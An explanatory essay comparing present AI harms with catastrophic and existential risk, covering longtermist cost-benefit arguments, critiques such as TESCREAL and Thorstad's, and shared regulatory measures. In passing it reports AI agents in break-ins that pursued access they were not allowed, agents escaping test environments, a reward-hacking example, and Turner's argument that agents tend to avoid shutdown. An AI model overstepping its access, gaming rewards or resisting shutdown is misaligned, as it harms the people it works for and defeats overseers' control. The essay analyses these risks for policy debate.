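Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres focus more on ideology than on money. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many people in these movements hope that technology will let humans, or some successor to them, overcome the limits of human life. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about their paper, discusses how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, became a dominant goal of AI research. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation goes back to Anglo-American eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock. They think this ideology is behind both the promise of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse.

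Gebru's institute has also studied the technology industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, according to TIME. She thinks people who imagine a sentient machine forget the human labour behind it.

The argument from the history of ideas has the same weakness as the argument about motives. It can't show that the risk of extinction isn't real, because a belief with ugly origins can still be true. The label also groups together people who want opposite things, since some longtermists want to build AGI quickly and others want to ban it. The argument also doesn't explain why someone like Volker Türk, whose job is to defend human rights, came to worry about existential risk.

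Gebru and Torres also criticise the decision to build AGI at all, using an argument that does not depend on eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their claim that developers cannot design a system to be safe if its uses are undefined. Engineers test a bridge for the traffic it will carry, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI system might do. Gebru and Torres would prefer researchers to build systems for specific tasks. Someone who fears extinction could accept this proposal for different reasons.

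### Learning

The last argument is that regulating existing AI systems prepares governments for later risks, which should appeal even to people who think that catastrophes matter most. Governments can use this work to acquire what they will need whatever form those risks take, including inspectors who understand AI, access to companies' records, a system for reporting accidents and courts that can hold developers liable. A government that has never made a company explain a faulty welfare algorithm is unlikely to do much better at overseeing a system that can plan to escape human control.

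Loi, Müller and Spielkamp hope that present decisions will "leave behind institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives." AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make AGI the sole focus of policy. One of its projects is to develop fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how a system might affect people's rights. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also describe how present harms could lead to catastrophe, with rights violations weakening democracies, which then fail to coordinate when an existential threat appears. They claim that longtermists neglect such complicated routes to catastrophe, but admit that this claim still needs empirical research.

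Self-driving cars provide some evidence that regulators can learn in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that American authorities concentrated on setting standards and gathering evidence, and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise, which was less cautious than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media is a less encouraging precedent. Regulators have had years to learn from the harms attributed to recommendation algorithms but have acted slowly, partly because it is harder to prove what those algorithms cause than to investigate a car crash.

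People who expect dangerous systems soon will object that this education takes too long and that many of its lessons are irrelevant. An inspector who has spent five years checking hiring software for bias may know nothing about stopping hundreds of AI agents from breaking out of a test environment. If such agents could do catastrophic damage within five years, a government would do better to train specialists in containment now.

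The best reply is to choose current rules whose lessons do carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor list "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops, such as compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. A reporting rule would cover both a biased benefits system and an escaped AI agent. With such a rule, the Australian government could have learned of the Medicare breach weeks earlier.

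Other measures involve a real conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because they spread power and give more people the means to defend themselves, but they accept that openness could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Experience with current harms will not resolve the disagreement over open models, because the two sides expect different kinds of AI.

Governments also have to use the opportunity. Kapoor and Narayanan complain in their essay on extraordinary intervention that the American federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures with support from both sides, such as transparency and auditing. Some duties to present victims would also teach regulators very little about advanced AI. Paying the Dutch parents is one such duty, and it is justified because they are owed the money.

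## The case for putting catastrophic risks first

Someone can agree that the Dutch government should pay the parents promptly and still think that catastrophic risks should come first when governments make new rules for AI. People often confuse the two main arguments for this view. One counts only people alive now, while the other, longtermism, also counts everyone who might live in the future. The first argument could hold even if longtermism is wrong.

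### Counting only people alive now

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Suppose that a government programme cuts the chance of human extinction in the next few years by 0.01 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.99%. Multiplying the cut by the number of people who would have died gives:

0.0001 × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000

The programme saves 820,000 lives "in expectation", meaning the average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It will almost certainly make no difference, but it has a one in 10,000 chance of saving everybody.

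If the effect were a thousand times smaller, the programme would save 820 expected lives. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which indicate that malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000. At that rate, saving 820 people with bednets would cost about $3.3 million, so the programme would have to cost less than that to do better. With the larger effect, it could cost up to $3.3 billion. Estimates of the effect can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand when nobody has ever observed the disaster in question.

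The calculation also counts only deaths, and the woman who loses her welfare payments usually survives. Comparing her loss with a small change in everyone's risk of dying requires a common measure, and governments generally use money.

### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply standard American cost-benefit analysis to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next 100 years from Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. They then reason as follows:

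1. The chance of avoiding all three disasters is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk this century, which is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. Each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. A package of preventive measures costing less than $400 billion would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
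4. American officials value an expected life saved by looking at what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. If workers want an extra $700 to accept an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death, the value is $7 million. That is the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and it makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and officials discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes even if nobody else counts.

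Shulman and Thornley chose these numbers to be cautious. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also use the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The third step is the most doubtful. The cut of 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the risk they estimate, is based on their own judgement, and they admit that a full defence would take more space. The package also allocates only up to $10 billion of its roughly $320 billion to AI safety and governance, with most of the rest going to pandemics. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by preventing outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19.

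Using Shulman and Thornley's values, $10 billion of AI spending alone would break even if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. That is a low bar for research funding. Regulation is harder to justify this way because much of its cost falls outside government budgets. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people of cures for diseases.

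### The longtermist argument

Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form of longtermism, on which effects on the far future, starting about 100 years from now, are the most important feature of our actions today. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The future will contain, in expectation, an enormous number of people.
2. The welfare of these people matters as much as ours, however far off they live.
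3. Some things we can do now would make the far future better, and the effect would last.
4. The expected benefits of the best of these actions are many times greater than any benefit we could produce in the near future.
5. When the stakes are this high, we ought to do roughly what is best, unless it breaks a serious moral prohibition or requires too great a sacrifice.
6. So in our most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money, we ought to choose something close to the best option for the far future.

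For the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the number of future lives. The smallest, 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), is based on the assumption that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species. The larger estimates, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴, include some chance that people settle other planets or create conscious digital beings. Greaves and MacAskill then calculate how many lives governments would save per $100 spent on reducing various risks. Their near-term benchmark is bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100.

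| Expected future lives | Asteroid detection | Pandemic preparation | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10²⁴ | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, the spending would have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

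If only living people count, the same assumptions favor bednets over AI safety. One chance in 100,000 of saving 8.2 billion people saves 82,000 lives in expectation, or about 0.008 lives per $100, which is a third of what bednets achieve. At about $12,000 per life, AI safety would still be a bargain by the Department of Transportation's standards. Including 100 trillion future people multiplies the benefit by about 12,000, which makes AI safety far more cost-effective than bednets.

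On the smallest estimate of the future population, however, bednets still save more lives per dollar than asteroid detection or pandemic preparation. AI safety saves the most on every estimate, but it is also the one for which Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion prevented only 0.001% of such catastrophes, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the smallest estimate. They consider that combination unreasonable but accept that the issue is contentious.

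The second premise also matters, because Greaves and MacAskill concede that discounting welfare even modestly just because it comes later would defeat their argument. Shulman and Thornley's calculation, by contrast, still holds at a discount rate of 7%.

### Irreversibility

The effects of most actions fade, so the third premise holds only if some actions have lasting effects. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* recounts Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. The survivors of the first war could probably rebuild civilisation.

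Human extinction is irreversible, which is a reason to prioritize preventing it that is separate from the number of deaths. A claimant who loses a lawsuit can appeal, and a government that has passed a bad law can repeal it and compensate people, but after an extinction nobody is left to correct the mistake. Even someone who counts only living people should therefore be reluctant to manage extinction risk by trial and error. The precautionary principle in law reflects a similar concern about irreversible damage.

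Persistent states can occur without extinction. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses superintelligent AI to take over the world and then hands power to an AI successor programmed with his ideology. Many people would still be born, but their lives would go worse. Preventing this outcome would therefore be valuable even on the view that the absence of future people is not bad in itself.

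Current harms can also be irreversible, as when an army kills the wrong man because of a faulty targeting system. But unlike after a catastrophe, other people and institutions survive to help his family and fix the system. A permanent harm may still reasonably come second to current harms if it is almost certain not to happen.

### Neglect

Work on a risk that few people address may achieve more than work on a larger one that already has plenty of money and staff, because the first people to work on a problem can usually choose the most effective measures. One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads beyond 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Whichever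 measure comes first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but the other then removes only 0.25.

Societies might neglect catastrophic risks because each person gains only a little from a safer world, while the few who work for it bear most of the burden, and because politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster.

It is less clear how neglected AI risk still is in 2026. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that the only major foundation focusing on it spent under $30 million a year, and Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending below $100 million a year. Governments have since held summits on the subject, and the Future of Life Institute alone has received more than $600 million, according to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Greaves and MacAskill call neglect crucial to their case, and they are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true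 if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

Neglect alone doesn't show that a risk deserves priority, since people also neglect threats that aren't real. Neglect can also be a reason to put current harms first. For example, officials neglected the Dutch parents' complaints for years.

### Tiny chances and distant effects

A common objection to longtermism is that tiny probabilities of vast outcomes would dominate every choice. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, so anyone who maximises expected value must take it, even though the 1,000 people will then almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

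They reply that refusing such gambles has its own drawback, which a long series of bets can illustrate. Each bet has a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a much bigger prize. Someone who prefers the sure thing at the start to the long shot at the end must at some point refuse a trivial drop in the odds, however large the prize becomes. They also note that people wear cycle helmets against risks of about one in a million, and that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety would, on their estimate, have a better than one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe. This second reply applies better to governments than to individuals since, as they accept, a donor who gives $10,000 might change the odds by only one in ten billion.

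This objection mostly doesn't apply to the argument about living people, because that argument counts at most 8.2 billion lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving all of them is worth 0.008 expected lives, and nobody would abandon a guaranteed rescue for that.

Longtermists also have to predict effects over centuries. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who does not foresee the scientific revolution and decides to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. We may be just as ignorant of what matters most. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a rational person can allow for unknown possibilities and still judge that work on AI safety is more likely to help than to backfire.

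This answer is most convincing for extinction. People trying to prevent it don't have to predict what anyone will do in the year 3000, only that future lives will on the whole be worth living. The answer is less convincing for detailed policies, because they can backfire. Safety research, for example, might make AI more useful and so speed up the release of dangerous systems. Someone who considers only the interests of people alive today also has to worry about policies backfiring, but only over decades.

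### Thorstad on the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists have overestimated how much future there is to save. He says they often use the total risk over a long time instead of the risk in each period, ignore the other dangers humanity would still face, and neglect how populations grow.

The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends on how dangerous later centuries are. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 19% adds only about five years on average, because a later disaster will probably cause extinction anyway. If the risk were 1% per century, a cut of one percentage point would add a hundred years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that people who believe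 humanity faces high risks should usually place less value on reducing them, which is the opposite of what most of them think.

Longtermists can avoid this result if risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and considers it poorly supported. Longtermists can answer that they don't need to be sure of it, because even a 1% chance of a safe future with 100 trillion people is worth a trillion lives in expectation. But that answer again relies mainly on a small chance of an enormous benefit.

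The case also depends on how fast the population grows. An online *Summary* of the paper on the three mistakes considers a model in which people settle other planets. If each planet takes 1,000 years to colonise, the model supports reducing extinction risk only if that risk stays below about 0.145% per century. Without the delay, the limit is almost ten times higher.

These criticisms do not affect the argument about living people. The 820,000 expected lives include only people who already exist, so the figure does not depend on whether humanity lasts another four centuries or another ten thousand.

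### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Thorstad's criticism of the usual reasoning about loss of control affects both arguments, since each depends on some probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Part of that reasoning is that AI systems will try to acquire resources because resources help with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

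People who fear loss of control argue that faulty training could produce systems without scruples. They cite an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because developers had rewarded it for seeing few dry tomato plants. Thorstad objects that many examples like this involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused.

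An older model's refusal in a chat is weak evidence about how agents with tools behave on long tasks. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence because the agents involved pursued access they should not have had, though they sought nothing close to control over humanity.

Thorstad also discusses a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, enter room A or enter room B, and it values these outcomes at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest value in only two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the agent avoids being switched off. More generally, options that keep more possibilities open are best under most ways of rearranging an agent's values.

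But developers do not choose an agent's values by shuffling them. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and the fact that someone could write down the reverse ranking does not mean that he nearly had it. He also imagines replacing shutdown with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If the number of options determined what most agents choose, most would now choose these states. Either this would work and developers would have an easy solution, or clever agents would see through the trick and the number of options would be a poor guide to what they do.

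He has found a real gap in the argument, but that does not show the risk is negligible. Someone could accept all his points and still give an AI catastrophe the 0.1% chance that Greaves and MacAskill assume. His paper also deals only with systems that seek power, not with people who use AI to make a pathogen. And if AI posed no risk, Shulman and Thornley's 17% would fall only to about 8%, which comes from nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

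### Who bears the cost

Expected-value calculations add up gains and losses regardless of who gets which. Suppose a government pays for a new AI safety institute by dismissing staff who handle appeals against benefit decisions. The calculation may still show a net gain, because everyone's risk of death falls slightly, even though a woman whose payments stopped waits another year for a hearing.

Some philosophers deny that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a serious loss to one. Their objection could apply to Shulman and Thornley's package, which by their calculation reduces each American's risk of death by about one chance in 1,800. Greaves and MacAskill answer this objection with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His service barely improves any other person's prospects, yet he may be obliged to serve. But they concede in a footnote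 that examples like this don't involve giving up a chance to save many identified people. A regulator who postpones help for known victims comes closer to doing that than the Briton does.

The objection applies to both arguments but is more serious for longtermism, because living people would give things up for benefits that go mostly to people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Thornley similarly say the longtermist argument "overshoots", since it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies that would restart civilisation, and voters would never accept that. They want governments to fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and to spend as much more for the sake of the future as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually for things like refuges. They expect this policy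 to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test.

Passing the test would not help the woman waiting for her appeal. A government could protect her by funding the institute from general taxation and keeping the appeals staff, but the cost-benefit calculation does not require this.

### Reasons without rights

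Neither argument relies on future people having rights. In their calculation, Shulman and Thornley assume only that living people matter. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that we ought to protect the far future because of how much good is at stake, not because anyone has a claim against us. Whether extinction would wrong anybody is a separate question. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a reply to critics of Greaves and MacAskill's fifth premise, argues that people can have decisive reasons to do what is best even when no duty requires it.

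A minister who funded catastrophe prevention because of either argument would have to move the money if she later found a project that did more good per dollar. A person's right, however, doesn't lapse whenever the money would do more good elsewhere.

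## Whether attention to one risk takes from the other

A government that dismisses staff who handle appeals to pay for an AI safety institute takes something from people with present complaints. People who make the distraction argument think concern about extinction does this all the time, usually less visibly. This argument predates ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines.

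Stated in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. The public, funders, researchers and legislators have limited attention, money and time for the dangers of AI.
2. When existential risk gets more of these, current harms get less than they would otherwise have had.
3. What current harms lose would have done more good there than it does against existential risk.
4. So people should talk about existential risk less and spend less on it.

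Whether attention to long-term risks takes resources from current harms is a factual question, separate from the dispute over where the money would do more good. Current harms could lose funding without the public becoming less concerned about them. Voters may worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while the committee that could regulate it spends its whole session on pathogens. The claim is also hard to test, because spending on current harms could rise every year and still be lower than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction.

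Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument differently, as a claim that talking about existential risk has four effects. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from current harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also alarmed people, so the alarm need not have caused the investment. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the evidence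 is worth examining separately from their conclusion.

### Public concern

The best evidence is about the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

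The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Depending on the study, participants rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing.

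| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

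The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 preregistered hypotheses, enough for some effects to appear by chance, so they adjusted their significance tests. After the adjustment, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Even after reading about extinction, participants still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

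In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. That caution is appropriate, because participants did not have to choose between risks. They could give every risk the top score, whereas a newspaper has limited space. The control group read nothing, so the study did not test the effect of replacing a story about bias with one about doomsday. Participants also answered after a single reading, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage.

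A survey experiment can show even less about legislators and funders, who have to divide a fixed calendar or budget. A senator might care about biased hiring software as much as before and still hold a hearing on superintelligence instead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise an open question. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure well-documented harms.

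Warnings about extinction may not move the public much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. If that is right, campaigners who lead with extinction are mostly missing a chance to win support. However, the test came before the break-ins of summer 2026, which gave people a concrete example of developers losing control of AI.

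### Money and researchers

The evidence on funding is older and more limited. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 check by Grunewald, made within months of the open letters. Grunewald found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that foundations were still funding work on them. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without giving a deadline.

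So funding for these groups did not collapse in the first year. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these grants before the letters appeared. The grants are also no evidence about later years, or about what the same groups would have received if nobody had been discussing extinction.

The Future of Life Institute's $600 million is a far larger sum, but it does not prove that concern about long-term risks takes money from work on current harms. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research, or to no cause. A foundation that moved its budget for work on discrimination to AI safety would be better evidence. Finding out how often this happens would mean following individual funders' budgets for several years.

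Researchers are easier to study because they leave a public record of who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, had a language model remove irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if it had keywords from both. They then classified authors by their papers and mapped who had written with whom.

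Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, but the calculation appears to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. At those rates, for every 100 collaborations between safety researchers, there would be about 36 across the divide and 77 between ethics researchers. That puts 177 out of 213 within a camp, which matches the reported 83.1% without counting any collaboration that involved a mixed author.

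Half of the regular authors in the sample had used the vocabulary of both fields. The remaining authors collaborated within their own camp more often than the roughly 50% expected from random pairing. Keywords are a crude measure of authors' interests, because an author can mention fairness in passing without caring much about it.

Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results cover authors instead of papers, and show that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two camps. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from the divide between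 the camps.

Separation between the fields also does not show that they compete. Two groups of researchers can ignore each other while both grow, and the sample contained slightly more pure ethics papers (2,959) than pure safety papers (2,874). The distraction argument depends on people going into safety research who would otherwise have studied discrimination, which co-authorship data cannot show. Roytburg and Miller suggest that quarrels over distraction may help to keep the fields apart, but they did not test this.

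### Legislators' time

Swoboda and colleagues give examples from legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. One of his reasons was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might do as much harm. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in 2023 when talk of extinction was at its height, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

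These cases show that politicians can deal with current harms while people around them discuss extinction, but not that current harms got as much time as they would have otherwise. The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave local air pollution to others. That is a reasonable defence of one summit as long as governments deal with discrimination elsewhere, and the laws they have passed are a better guide to whether they do.

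Legislators have also used the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The peers listed cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term risks. They considered catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

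Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some distraction, even if not much. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, for example, might be a priority for someone worried about current harms but nearly useless against loss of control. A regulator with resources for only one project would then have to choose.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Some researchers have tried to reduce the number of such choices. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, went further by proposing a way for the two communities to work together without settling their differences. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do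 but leave open why. For example, two neighbours who want a lower speed limit on their street, one because of her children and the other because of the noise, could sign the same petition without discussing which reason matters more.

Stix and Maas recommend that people agree on practical policies without settling their underlying disagreement when it is unlikely to be resolved soon and they share an urgent practical problem. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement of this approach. They also think division is harmful, because policymakers may start to treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups.

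Their evidence for this comes from the history of other technologies:

- In the early 2000s a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to get politicians involved in developing it responsibly.
- Biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards. Stix and Maas credit the meeting with encouraging an informed public debate.
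- During the Cold War, technical and social scientists united against defences designed to shoot down ballistic missiles. They kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the treaty of 1972 that limited such defences.

Three selected cases cannot show that unity causes influence, and the governments that signed the 1972 treaty had their own reasons for doing so. The missile case is still useful because the scientists agreed on a specific policy. A general statement that all AI risks matter would not have the same effect.

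Further argument may not make such agreements unnecessary. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle settle these questions, but perhaps only after a failure had happened. The study compares optimists with pessimists, but many critics who put current harms first are not optimists. Their disagreement with the pessimists may depend more on values, such as what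 a state owes to people it has wronged.

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) suggests borrowing from ordinary risk management. Competent managers at a chemicals company work to prevent a spill this year and also prepare for the day when its whole business model becomes unworkable. They list the risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and respond in proportion. They may reduce a risk, pass it to someone else (such as an insurer), stop the activity that causes it, or tolerate it. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely could therefore agree to list it as a risk and argue for tolerating it for now.

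This approach makes the distraction argument more precise, because a critic would have to show that regulators' attention is too scarce to cover both kinds of risk. It does less to settle priorities, because it requires a probability for each risk, and the probability of an AI catastrophe is one of the main things in dispute. Sætra and Danaher also accept that some critics would refuse to take part. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Gebru and Torres connect the warnings to eugenics. Critics who believe this are unlikely to work with the other side on a table of risks. Sætra and Danaher see a slim chance that even these critics would join a politically convenient truce on a few measures, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military AI.

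### Audits, incident reports and liability

The same measures can reduce current harms and long-term risks when the two have a common cause. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argues that many do, because developers don't know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition encourages them to release systems before checking them properly. Its example of the first problem is an American health system that used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm estimated need from past spending. Because less had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. This discrimination was unintended, as it would be if a machine turned the world into paperclips. Brauner and Chan helped to draft the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so they had an interest in showing that it did not compete with work on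 present harms. They admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

One proposal is for independent auditors to examine AI companies and their systems. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they might also detect a system that can copy itself or escape human control. People concerned with current harms and people concerned with long-term risks could both support a law that gives auditors access to models and lets a regulator punish companies that refuse. But the auditors would need different skills. One might compare error rates between ethnic groups, while another might give an agent an impossible task to see whether it breaks out of its test environment. An audit office that can hire only ten people would still have to decide how many to hire for each kind of work.

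It is hard to decide what counts as an incident for incident reporting. A rule limited to the most capable models would have covered the agent in the Australian Medicare portal but missed the much simpler risk score that helped to ruin Dutch parents. A rule limited to harm suffered by individuals would have covered the parents but might have missed the portal, where OpenAI found no sign that patients' records had been exposed. A broader definition would include both, but the same officials would have more reports to read.

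Liability makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it, and as Sætra and Danaher point out, it deters as well as compensates. The welfare claimant could recover what she lost, and Hugging Face could recover the cost of the break-in. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, liability gives it no further reason to avoid a larger one. After an extinction, there would be nobody to sue. People who fear catastrophe still have a reason to support liability, because it makes companies pay for the smaller failures of control that may come first. They will probably want other safeguards too, including some that critics like Kapoor and Narayanan resist, such as licences for powerful models.

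### Open-weight models

Limits on open-weight models are much harder to agree on. Someone who fears engineered pathogens would consider it an especially bad mistake to publish the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers it has learned in training), because nobody can recall the copies and users can train the safeguards away. People who value open models for spreading power, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, may think a ban would favor the largest companies. A ban would also deprive outside researchers of models they could examine for bias.

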